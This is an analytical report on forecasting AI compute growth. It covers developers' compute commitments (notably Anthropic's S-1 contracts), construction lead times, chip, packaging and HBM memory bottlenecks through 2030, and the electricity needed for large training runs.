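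If fivefold and tenfold growth are the only possibilities, ordering for tenfold growth earns more on average only when that growth is at least 60% likely. Even then, the higher average may not justify the larger order if fivefold growth would bankrupt the company. So a developer can sincerely expect tenfold growth and still order for much less.

A developer's margins determine how far it can miss its revenue forecast and survive. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much as it could afford in the 10th-percentile scenario, an outcome worse than about 90% of those it considered possible. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* also quotes Amodei as saying that margins set the size of the buffer. A developer that plans to spend 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute can fall 42% short of its forecast before the compute bill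 alone exceeds its revenue. At 48 cents, Anthropic's figure for the second quarter of 2026, it can fall 52% short. A developer that forecasts tenfold growth in a year and grows fivefold falls 50% short.

Research also gives a developer some slack. In a simplified example on the podcast, Amodei supposed that a developer pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers, and uses the other half for research, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the developer gives more chips to research and may lose money. If demand is higher, it moves chips from research to customers and makes a larger profit. On this account, a profit mostly means that the company underestimated demand. This slack is limited, because moving every research chip to customers would only double the developer's sales and would leave it with no next model to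 sell.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that someone who expects AI to match a country of geniuses within one to three years should be buying trillions of dollars of compute. Amodei replied that suppliers couldn't produce that much, that being wrong by a year would destroy the company, and that each extra dollar of research compute adds less than the one before. But Amodei expected the industry as a whole to reach that level of spending. The industry was adding perhaps 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and tripling the amount each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. Amodei was contrasting Anthropic's caution with competitors who, by Amodei's account, had not done the arithmetic, so the description of Anthropic's prudence deserves some skepticism.

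In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that it had ordered too little compute. Its revenue grew far faster than tenfold, so it had to buy the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that it used in the third quarter. If that compute cost $2.74 per H100e-hour and the multi-year price was $1.70, as guessed in the previous section, the same capacity ordered in advance would have cost about $3.1 billion. The $1.9 billion difference is more than three times the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed that loss mainly on the short-term compute and on a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

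OpenAI made the opposite mistake on a small scale when it planned its compute spending for more revenue than it earned in the autumn.

### Anthropic's contracts

The size of Anthropic's orders became public when it filed its prospectus (S-1) on October 26, 2026. Estimates of its total commitments then ranged from $542 billion to about $800 billion, depending on what the writer counted. An amended filing a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, and another on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

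Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion, half of the total, by the end of 2030. The rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic could pay for the first twelve months of its commitments from the cash it held before its public offering. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. If compute still takes 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, three times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue growth of 1.5x a year would be enough.

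A forecaster can also read the schedule as a lower bound on Anthropic's compute. The company was spending on compute at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter, so the $70.7 billion it has committed for the following year means growth of about 1.8x. To keep growing at 4x, it would have to spend around $160 billion, more than twice that commitment. It can buy more compute, but only from sellers who have not already promised their capacity to someone else, and AWS says its capacity is sold out into 2028.

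Some commitments are firmer than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion as they deliver capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. Its contracts with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can give notice to end them once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions that hadn't yet been met or came with a right to cancel.

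Many of those conditions concern the suppliers' finances. Part of Anthropic's agreement with the cloud company Lambda, worth $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its facility, and another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its best efforts to find financing. Anthropic warns investors that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if such suppliers can't borrow. A credit squeeze could therefore slow the growth of compute even for a developer with plenty of cash.

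Anthropic's customers make much shorter commitments to it than it makes to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly one-eightieth of Anthropic's own current commitments. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who agree to minimum spending over several years, which narrows the gap but reduces its margin somewhat.

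### Longer lead times

The buyer's gamble gets harder as projects get bigger, because bigger projects take longer. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI built a forecast on this in the essay on lead times mentioned earlier, in which investors pay for one tenfold increase in compute at a time and wait to see what it earns. The lead time, from the decision to working capacity, sets the length of that wait. Edelman and Ho estimate it from whatever is hardest to get at each scale:

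| Main constraint | Developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

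Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute spending adds about a year to lead times. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but with longer lead times, Edelman and Ho expect it to reach that level around 2035.

Five years looks like a lot of delay for fewer than two tenfold increases, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose that a developer multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round of investment, and that a round takes one year at $15 billion and longer as the developer grows. At 2.2x a year a tenfold increase takes 2.92 years, so the total time is

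**Years = 2.92 × (x + d × x² ÷ 2)**

where x is the number of tenfold increases and d is how many years each one adds to a round. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.82 tenfold increases. With no added lead time, the developer gets there in 5.3 years, or late 2030. With a year added per tenfold increase, it takes 10.2 years, or late 2035. The delay is large because every round gets slower, and each later round has to wait for it.

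The result depends heavily on d, and Edelman and Ho aren't consistent about it. Elsewhere in the essay they write as if their central estimate were eight months, and they think four is plausible. In this model, eight months gives early 2034 and four months gives mid-2032.

Edelman and Ho also raise several objections to their own forecast of a slowdown. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project that size usually takes about two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can put up several buildings at once. If tests of AI models became good enough to predict revenue, investors wouldn't have to wait for sales. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown because they doubt that companies can shorten lead times enough to avoid one.

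Developers can also save time by committing to the slow parts of a project before the expensive ones. Under its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic secures data center capacity early and waits to commit to chips until it knows more about what it will need. If Google's spending is typical, the data center is about a third of the cost, so a developer can start the slowest part without risking most of the money.

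Spending has sped up since the essay came out. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than the 2.2x a year that Edelman and Ho projected. The record power capacity of a single data center has grown 2.3x a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Investors also didn't wait for each round of results, as Anthropic's contracts to 2045 show.

That is evidence against the forecast, but only for the short term. Developers have avoided much of the wait by renting data centers that cloud companies had already started building. Renting won't avoid the wait once they need more chips than existing factories can make. The longest lead times in the table apply at around $300 billion of compute, and no developer had reached that scale in 2026. Edelman and Ho also expected that developers could keep growing training runs 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share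 of their compute for training.

### A model that recommends $25 trillion

Some economic models imply that companies should be investing far more in AI than they do. In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, investment buys compute and research, which let AI do more of the work in the economy. This raises output and leaves more to invest. The model calculates the investment path that maximizes consumption over time, giving future consumption somewhat less weight than present consumption. With its default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output. The largest cloud companies actually spent about one-fiftieth of that in 2025.

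Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all the work those wages pay for, getting there a year sooner might be worth tens of trillions of dollars, so it would make sense to spend trillions to speed it up.

GATE's investor is an imaginary planner who cares about the whole economy. Real investors receive only part of the benefit, because AI companies compete with each other and customers keep much of the gain. When Potlogea and Ho adjusted the model so that investors ignore most of the wider benefits of research, initial investment barely changed. Adding a 50% chance that AI never does more than 30% of tasks lowered initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still far above actual spending, and they say they can't fully explain the difference.

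Financial risk probably explains much of companies' caution. A company that invests too much in 2025 still owes its suppliers and can go bankrupt before the demand arrives, whereas a planner who does the same wastes resources, but the economy can use the chips later. Lead times also matter. GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive but doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build a factory, which Edelman and Ho think makes it too optimistic. Potlogea and Ho also list expected regulation and taxes, the difficulty of automating physical work, and conformity among possible reasons for caution.

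The GATE paper concludes that current investment is probably somewhat too low, without accounting for the harms that AI development might cause. But GATE's forecasts of what companies will spend in the next few years have been wrong by a factor of about fifty.

### Chip and memory makers' bets

Chip makers take the same risk as developers but have to plan further ahead. Upgrading a factory takes about two years, partly because ASML, which makes most of the key machines, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Building a new factory takes four or five years. Chip makers have good reason to be cautious, because building too much leaves them with half-empty plants and falling prices, while building too little delays or loses sales but doesn't put them out of business.

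The supply of chips in 2026 depends on the demand manufacturers expected two to five years earlier. In Vanguard's figures, hyperscaler capex slipped from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, so a manufacturer planning its 2026 capacity at the end of 2023 had seen no growth in its customers' spending that year. By 2026 that spending was five times higher. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip makers and investors reacted with disbelief.

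According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025. The factories that make the processors had spare capacity. Memory prices have since risen sharply, which raises the cost of every data center and therefore the revenue needed to repay it.

Buyers can persuade manufacturers to expand by taking over some of the risk. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for computing capacity, equipment and energy. A chip maker with a signed order doesn't have to guess whether the customer will still want the chips, but it must still trust that the customer will be able to pay. Such orders can't increase supply much right away. If manufacturers respond by upgrading existing factories, the extra chips will arrive around 2028, and those from new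 factories around 2030 or 2031.

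## Chips and memory

An AI chip passes through four stages before it reaches a data center. A chip factory makes the processor, a memory maker builds the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds it data, a packaging plant joins the two, and an assembler installs the result in a server. A shortage at any stage delays finished chips, so a supply forecast has to estimate all four.

### From wafer to server

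Chip factories print dozens of processors at a time on a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon, and then cut it into pieces called dies. AI processors need the most advanced manufacturing processes, which the industry labels 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's wafers that use these processes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data estimates output by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by a typical price per wafer, about $20,000 for 3-nanometer. This gives 1.09 million advanced wafers worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025, 30% more than a year earlier. The method uses a fixed price, so if TSMC raised its prices, the true growth was lower.

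HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers stack eight or twelve DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The market research firm TrendForce expects the stacking capacity of the two Korean companies to rise from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*).

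TSMC also does most of the packaging. Its CoWoS process puts the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's midpoint estimates of CoWoS capacity at TSMC are about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. By these estimates, capacity grew 2.6x in 2024, 1.9x in 2025 and about 1.4x in 2026.

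Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble the packaged chips, ordinary DRAM, storage drives and networking equipment into servers. Epoch AI's component data leave out this stage. Assembly lines are easier to add than chip factories, but assemblers still can't ship servers without memory.

| Stage | Main producers | Capacity | Expansion | Time to add more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
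| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC | About 360,000 wafers a month (late 2025) | 1.3x in 2025 | Two years to upgrade a factory, four to five to build one |
| HBM stacking | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 380,000 wafers a month at the two Korean companies | 1.4x by the end of 2027 | New memory factories add little before 2028 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 100,000 wafers a month (end of 2026) | 1.4x in 2026 | Shorter than for chip factories; TSMC more than doubled capacity in 2024 |
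| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Usually shorter than for chips |

The wafer counts in different rows aren't comparable, because a packaging wafer holds fewer chips than a processor wafer and an HBM wafer holds only memory.

AI chips take a few months to produce. Epoch AI estimates that a chip goes on sale about ten weeks after its processor wafer leaves the factory and about eight weeks after packaging begins. Chip sales in one quarter therefore mostly reflect how much the factories could make in the previous quarter.

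### The limit moves from packaging to memory

To find out which stage limits production, Epoch AI estimated how much of each component the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used in 2025. They used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking chips. AI companies can get more processor wafers by outbidding phone makers, but this doesn't work for HBM because it has few other buyers.

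Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main limit. The four designers were using nearly all HBM by the second half of 2025, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the machines.

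Memory is likely to remain the limit in 2027. TrendForce expects packaging capacity to grow 83% by the end of that year, about twice as fast as the Korean companies' stacking capacity. (TrendForce counts 150,000 packaging wafers a month before the expansion, more than Epoch AI does, probably because it includes plants outside TSMC.)

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

A forecaster can estimate supply by starting with the number of wafers that factories will make and narrowing it down to the share available for one training run. The table follows the chip estimate in Epoch AI's 2024 report on scaling to 2030. The last column applies the steps in turn, using the geometric mean of each range because the ranges are wide.

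| Step | Epoch AI's assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers made by 2030 | 10–37 million | 19 million |
| Share used for data center AI chips | About 20% | 3.8 million |
| Work the resulting world stock could do in a year | 2×10³⁰ to 4×10³¹ FLOP | 9×10³⁰ FLOP |
| One developer's share | 10–40% | 1.8×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Fraction used for training | About 80% | 1.4×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Length of the run | 2–9 months | 5×10²⁹ FLOP |

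Epoch AI's median estimate is 9×10²⁹ FLOP, from about 100 million H100e devoted to one training run. At 8-bit speed and 40% utilization, those chips would take about 130 days. Its estimates range from 20 million to 400 million H100e. The 100 million includes only one developer's training chips. If that developer has 20% of the world's chips and uses 80% of those for training, the world would need roughly 600 million H100e.

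Epoch AI also estimated how many chips would be needed to meet demand. If training compute grew 4x a year, it would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which would take almost 20 million H100e. The median projected supply would allow a run more than four times as large.

The range is wide mainly because the growth rate is uncertain. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted to about 35% more chips a year because prices were rising too. AMD's more optimistic forecast implied about 60%. Packaging capacity had recently grown by 30% to 100% a year, so Epoch AI used that as its range. Over six years, output grows about 5-fold at 30% a year and 64-fold at 100%.

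The 80% share of compute for training looks too high. It seems to come from assuming that a developer uses about as much compute to serve a model as to train it. While the developer serves last year's model, it trains a new one that needs four times as much compute, so training takes four-fifths of the total. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training combined. Replacing 80% with 50% cuts the largest possible training run by more than a third.

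The wafer assumption, however, now looks low. Epoch AI assumed that advanced wafer production would grow 5–20% a year, but it grew about 30% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI also calculated that if TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips from 2024 on, the largest training run would be between 1×10³⁰ and 2×10³¹ FLOP, roughly ten times the main estimate.

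### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast, published in April 2025 as background to the scenario *AI 2027*, covers a shorter period. It splits growth into the total area of AI chips that factories make each year and the computing power per unit of area.

**Growth in compute produced = growth in chip area × growth in compute per unit of area**

Dean expected packaging capacity to double each year, but divided that by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which leaves growth of about 1.65x a year. The same calculation for HBM, where manufacturers are moving to taller stacks, gives the same growth rate. For compute per unit of area, Dean used Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x a year. Multiplying 1.65x by 1.35x gives combined growth of about 2.2x a year.

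| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Compute made (H100e) | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Total at year-end (H100e) | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

Multiplying 1.65 by 1.35 gives the annual growth of production, but Dean uses about the same figure, 2.25x a year, for growth of the world's stock. The two rates are close when production grows steadily.

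So far the forecast has held up well. Dean expected a total of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million sold. TSMC's average packaging capacity is about 1.6x as large in 2026 as in 2025, close to Dean's forecast of 1.65x.

Dean expects processor wafers to become the limit after 2027. AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's advanced production in 2023, but that production was growing only about 15% a year. Once AI chips account for a large part of it, their output can't keep growing 1.65x a year, and Dean lowers the rate to about 1.25x. With compute per unit of area still growing 1.35x a year, total compute production would grow 1.7x a year. Over three years it would grow about 5x, compared with 11x at the earlier rate.

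The date depends on how quickly TSMC expands. Suppose AI chips take 12% of advanced wafers in 2025 and the wafer area they need grows 1.65x a year. If total wafer output grows 15% a year, AI's share reaches about 25% in 2027 and 51% in 2029. If output grows 30% a year, as it did in 2025, the share is only 31% in 2029. On these numbers, AI companies could still outbid phone makers for wafers for a year or two after 2027, at rising prices.

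The limit could come sooner for the newest chips. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses the 3-nanometer process, which phone makers also need and which accounted for only about 41% of advanced wafers at the end of 2025. Samsung, a smaller competitor to TSMC in making processors, expects orders for its more advanced processes to exceed its capacity in 2027, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026).

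### What chip sales show

Epoch AI estimates sales mainly by dividing chip companies' reported revenue by an estimated price for each type of chip. Computing power sold has grown 2.5x per year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean forecast and far slower than the roughly 6x growth of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first went on sale in large numbers.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found the change too small to distinguish from chance. Any slowdown could also be a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia recorded no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. If the first large Rubin shipments raise growth above 2.5x in early 2027, that will be weak evidence about the long-run trend.

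A new product can distort a single quarter's growth. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e, as Epoch AI reported in November. Doubling every quarter for a year would multiply quarterly output by 16. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that the company forecast its AI chip revenue to rise only 30%, from $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter to $21.7 billion in the fourth.

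H100e figures also leave out improvements in memory speed, which matter because running a model depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total compute grew 2.6x between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x.

### Why memory ran short

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM to store the same amount of data. The vertical connections take up space on each die, so fewer dies fit on a wafer. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one fault can ruin the whole stack. For example, if each die has a 98% chance of surviving the process, about 85% of eight-die stacks will work, but only 78% of twelve-die stacks. New generations make the ratio worse. Samsung said in October that its next two kinds of HBM will have larger dies and need more manufacturing steps.

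Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same supply of wafers, so making more HBM leaves less ordinary DRAM. A Samsung executive expects HBM to take nearly 30% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2027, up from about 20%, according to 卜 (2026), in *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%*. Suppose a factory with 100 wafers increases the number it uses for HBM from 20 to 30, and HBM needs three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. The factory then makes 50% more HBM but 12.5% less ordinary DRAM. Its total memory output falls by about 8%, so it would have to expand by about 8% to make as much as before.

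Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports TrendForce's August 2026 estimate that contract prices for server DRAM rose 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise a further 270% in 2026. Prices nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose more than 50% in the second, but TrendForce forecast rises of only 13–18% in the third quarter and 3–8% in the fourth. Prices of storage drives for data centers also more than tripled.

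HBM prices have moved on a different schedule. TrendForce expected the price of HBM4, the newest generation, to stay flat through the rest of 2026, but it expects the average price of HBM to rise 122% in 2027, from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit. At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 would go from about $3,850 to about $8,500. (A B300 uses an older and cheaper generation of HBM, so its actual cost may rise less.)

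Epoch AI estimates that memory, the largest cost in making an AI chip, rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If the price of that memory rises 122% and other components cost the same, the total cost of components rises 77%.

Most of the extra money spent on HBM in 2027 will therefore pay for higher prices. 许 (2026), in *高盛存储专家会*, reports that a TrendForce analyst expects HBM revenue to grow more than 230%, to over $200 billion. After accounting for the price increase, the amount of HBM would grow only about 50%, close to the 54% growth that TrendForce forecasts for AI chip shipments.

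Memory also takes a growing part of cloud companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts it at 47% of their capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capex grows 50%. By these figures, for every $100 of capex in 2026, spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $53 in 2026 to $48 in 2027. It is hard to see how cloud companies would install many more AI chips with that budget, so the 68% is probably too high.

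Chip designers are responding by using less memory per chip. Replacing 12-layer HBM stacks with 8-layer ones would let the same supply of DRAM dies make up to 50% more stacks, so factories could produce more H100e. However, each chip would hold less data, which would make it less useful for running large models. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that the 8-layer version also costs 10–20% more for the same amount of memory, because every stack needs its own base die.

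### When the shortage might end

SK Hynix gives the longest estimate, telling investors in October 2026 that memory would stay scarce until 2030. It also said that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. It has signed long-term contracts, usually for five years, with 14 customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its claim to be sold out through 2029 also counts orders it is still negotiating. Samsung said the next day that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 and expected supply to stay tight in 2028.

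Independent forecasters expect a shorter shortage. The TrendForce analyst expects DRAM prices to rise until the first half of 2028, because memory makers lack clean-room space (the dust-free halls where they make chips) and face long waits for machines. Samsung and SK Hynix can each add 80,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in 2027, but new factories won't contribute much before 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expects ordinary DRAM prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic. It expects the gap between supply and demand to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible fall in the market in 2029, according to Chiang's *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (2026).

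The memory makers know their own factories and order books better than anyone, but they also benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because that encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion for SK Hynix, 80% of it operating profit. Customers also tend to ask for more than they need during a shortage, hoping to get enough. SK Hynix requires deposits, which discourage customers from overstating their needs in signed contracts but not in requests.

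SK Hynix is also preparing for the possibility that demand falls short of its expectations. It plans to build the shells of its new factories early, but open the clean rooms in phases and install machines only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*. Building the shells early shortens the wait for new capacity if demand holds up, and phasing the rest limits the losses if it doesn't.

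A reasonable forecast is that HBM supply will limit chip production through 2027 and that the shortage will ease at some point in 2028, when the new factories start producing. For the shortage to last until 2030, demand would have to keep growing as fast as those factories can add supply. That could happen, but AI companies would have to keep paying for the additional memory.

### Correcting a money-based forecast

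A forecaster who starts from revenue or capex can miss a memory shortage because spending keeps rising. The shortage affects the calculation through compute per dollar. Suppose a company's capex grows 70% in a year, about the average rate for hyperscalers since GPT-4's release.

| Change in compute per dollar | Compute bought in a year | Compute bought a year after three such years |
|---|---|---|
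| Rises 30% | 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2x | 10.8x |
| Stays the same | 1.7 × 1.0 = 1.7x | 4.9x |
| Falls 20% | 1.7 × 0.8 = 1.4x | 2.5x |

The same spending plan yields more than four times as much compute in the first case as in the last. If compute per dollar fell by 41%, the company would get no more compute than the year before, despite spending 70% more.

A forecaster can estimate which case applies from the price of memory:

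**Change in compute per dollar = improvement from better chips ÷ (1 + memory's share of spending × rise in memory prices)**

Suppose that better chips would provide 1.3x as much compute per dollar if memory prices stayed constant, and that memory is half of spending. If memory prices rise 60%, the company's costs rise 30%, which cancels the improvement. If they rise 122%, costs rise 61% and compute per dollar falls about 20%.

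The last case is too pessimistic for 2027, because the 122% price increase is TrendForce's forecast for HBM alone. For ordinary DRAM, it forecasts quarterly price increases that start at 5–10% and shrink to 0–5%, for a total of about 19% over the year. A company that spends equally on the two would see its memory prices rise about 70%. Compute per dollar would fall by about 4%, and 70% more capex would buy about 1.6x as much compute.

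TrendForce's shipment forecast is more hopeful. TrendForce expects cloud capex to grow 60% in 2027 and shipments of AI chips to grow 54%. If the average chip is also 35% more powerful, buyers get 2.1x as much compute, and compute per dollar rises 30%. To match the recent growth of 2.5x, the average chip would have to be about 1.6x as powerful as in 2026. Dean expected a Rubin chip to be 2.4x as fast as the B200, so this is possible, but only if Rubin and similar chips make up a large part of shipments.

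The two estimates for 2027 are therefore about 1.6x and 2.1x. The shipment forecast is the better guide because it counts chips directly and doesn't depend on a guess about memory's share of a buyer's budget. Both estimates are lower than the 2.4x implied by 60% capex growth if compute per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, its average rate from 2023 to 2025.

Forecasters should correct for a supply shortage only once. If factories can make only twice as much compute as last year, buyers as a group get twice as much, whatever they spend. If their spending also doubles, compute per dollar stays the same, and if it triples, compute per dollar falls by a third. A forecaster who caps the forecast at factory output and then reduces it for high prices counts the shortage twice. An individual company, however, can get a larger share of the chips by outspending its competitors.

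## Electricity and data centers

Chips need buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. In late 2026 the largest AI data centers each use about a gigawatt (GW), or one billion watts, which is somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Forecasters disagree about whether companies can keep adding power capacity as fast as factories produce chips.

### How much power a training run needs

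A run's power draw depends on its size, its length and the efficiency of the chips:

**Power = FLOP ÷ (duration × utilization × FLOP per joule) × overhead**

A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in a second, so a chip's FLOP per joule is its speed divided by its power. An H100 draws 700 watts, which gives about 1.4×10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit. Overhead is the power that everything else on the site uses. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, estimates that the rest of the server roughly doubles a chip's power use, and that cooling and other losses add another 10–30%. Epoch AI uses a total figure of 1,700 watts per H100, or 2.4 times the chip's own draw.

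The table applies the formula to a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, the size Epoch AI projects for 2030 if training compute keeps growing 4x a year. It assumes 8-bit training on chips four times as efficient as the H100, about what Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.28x a year implies for 2030.

| Term | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Duration | 200 days | 1.2×10²² FLOP per second |
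| Utilization | 40% | 2.9×10²² FLOP per second at peak speed |
| Chip efficiency | 1.1×10¹³ FLOP per joule | 2.5 GW for the chips |
| Overhead | 2.4 | 6 GW for the site |

The result is very sensitive to run length and number format:

| Duration | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12 GW | 25 GW |
| 200 days | 6 GW | 12 GW |
| 300 days | 4 GW | 8 GW |

A developer with only 4 GW can therefore still do the 8-bit run, but it takes 300 days instead of 100. That delay is a serious disadvantage when competitors are releasing new models every few months. Among recent large runs with a published length, the longest lasted 180 days. EPRI warns that less precise numbers can make training less effective or lower utilization, so the saving from 8-bit training may be smaller than in the table.

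### Projections for 2027 and 2030

EPRI's forecast converts the formula into growth rates:

**Growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)**

With compute growing 4x, runs getting 26% longer and chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the power needed for a training run grows about 2.3x a year. This is close to the 2.2x that EPRI measured directly for frontier runs since 2018. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 needed about 150 megawatts (MW) in 2025, about seven times as much as GPT-4.

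EPRI assumes that each year until 2030, compute grows 4.2x, efficiency improves 33–52%, and runs lengthen by only 10–20%, because many already last more than 100 days. Epoch AI summarizes the result as power growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, which brings the largest run to 4–16 GW in 2030. The difference between those two rates compounds to a factor of four over five years, which accounts for the whole range. The high end requires developers to respond to the limit on run length by building bigger clusters, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead. EPRI also didn't model whether power companies could supply this much electricity, so 4–16 GW is an estimate of what continued scaling would need.

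In its 2024 estimate of supply, Epoch AI expected a single site to reach 1–5 GW by 2030, enough for training runs of 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. The low end came from Amazon's contract for 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end from reports of a 5 GW campus for OpenAI. For a developer that links several US sites, Epoch AI estimated 2–45 GW, enough for 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP. The table shows how it reached its central estimate of 8 GW and the effect of two later figures: EPRI's projection that US AI data centers could pass 50 GW by 2030, and OpenAI's use of about half its compute for research and training.

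| Step | Epoch AI, 2024 | With later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Power for US AI data centers in 2030 | 30 GW | 50 GW |
| Largest developer's share | 33% | 33% |
| Fraction used for one run | 80% | 50% |
| Power for the run | 8 GW | 8 GW |

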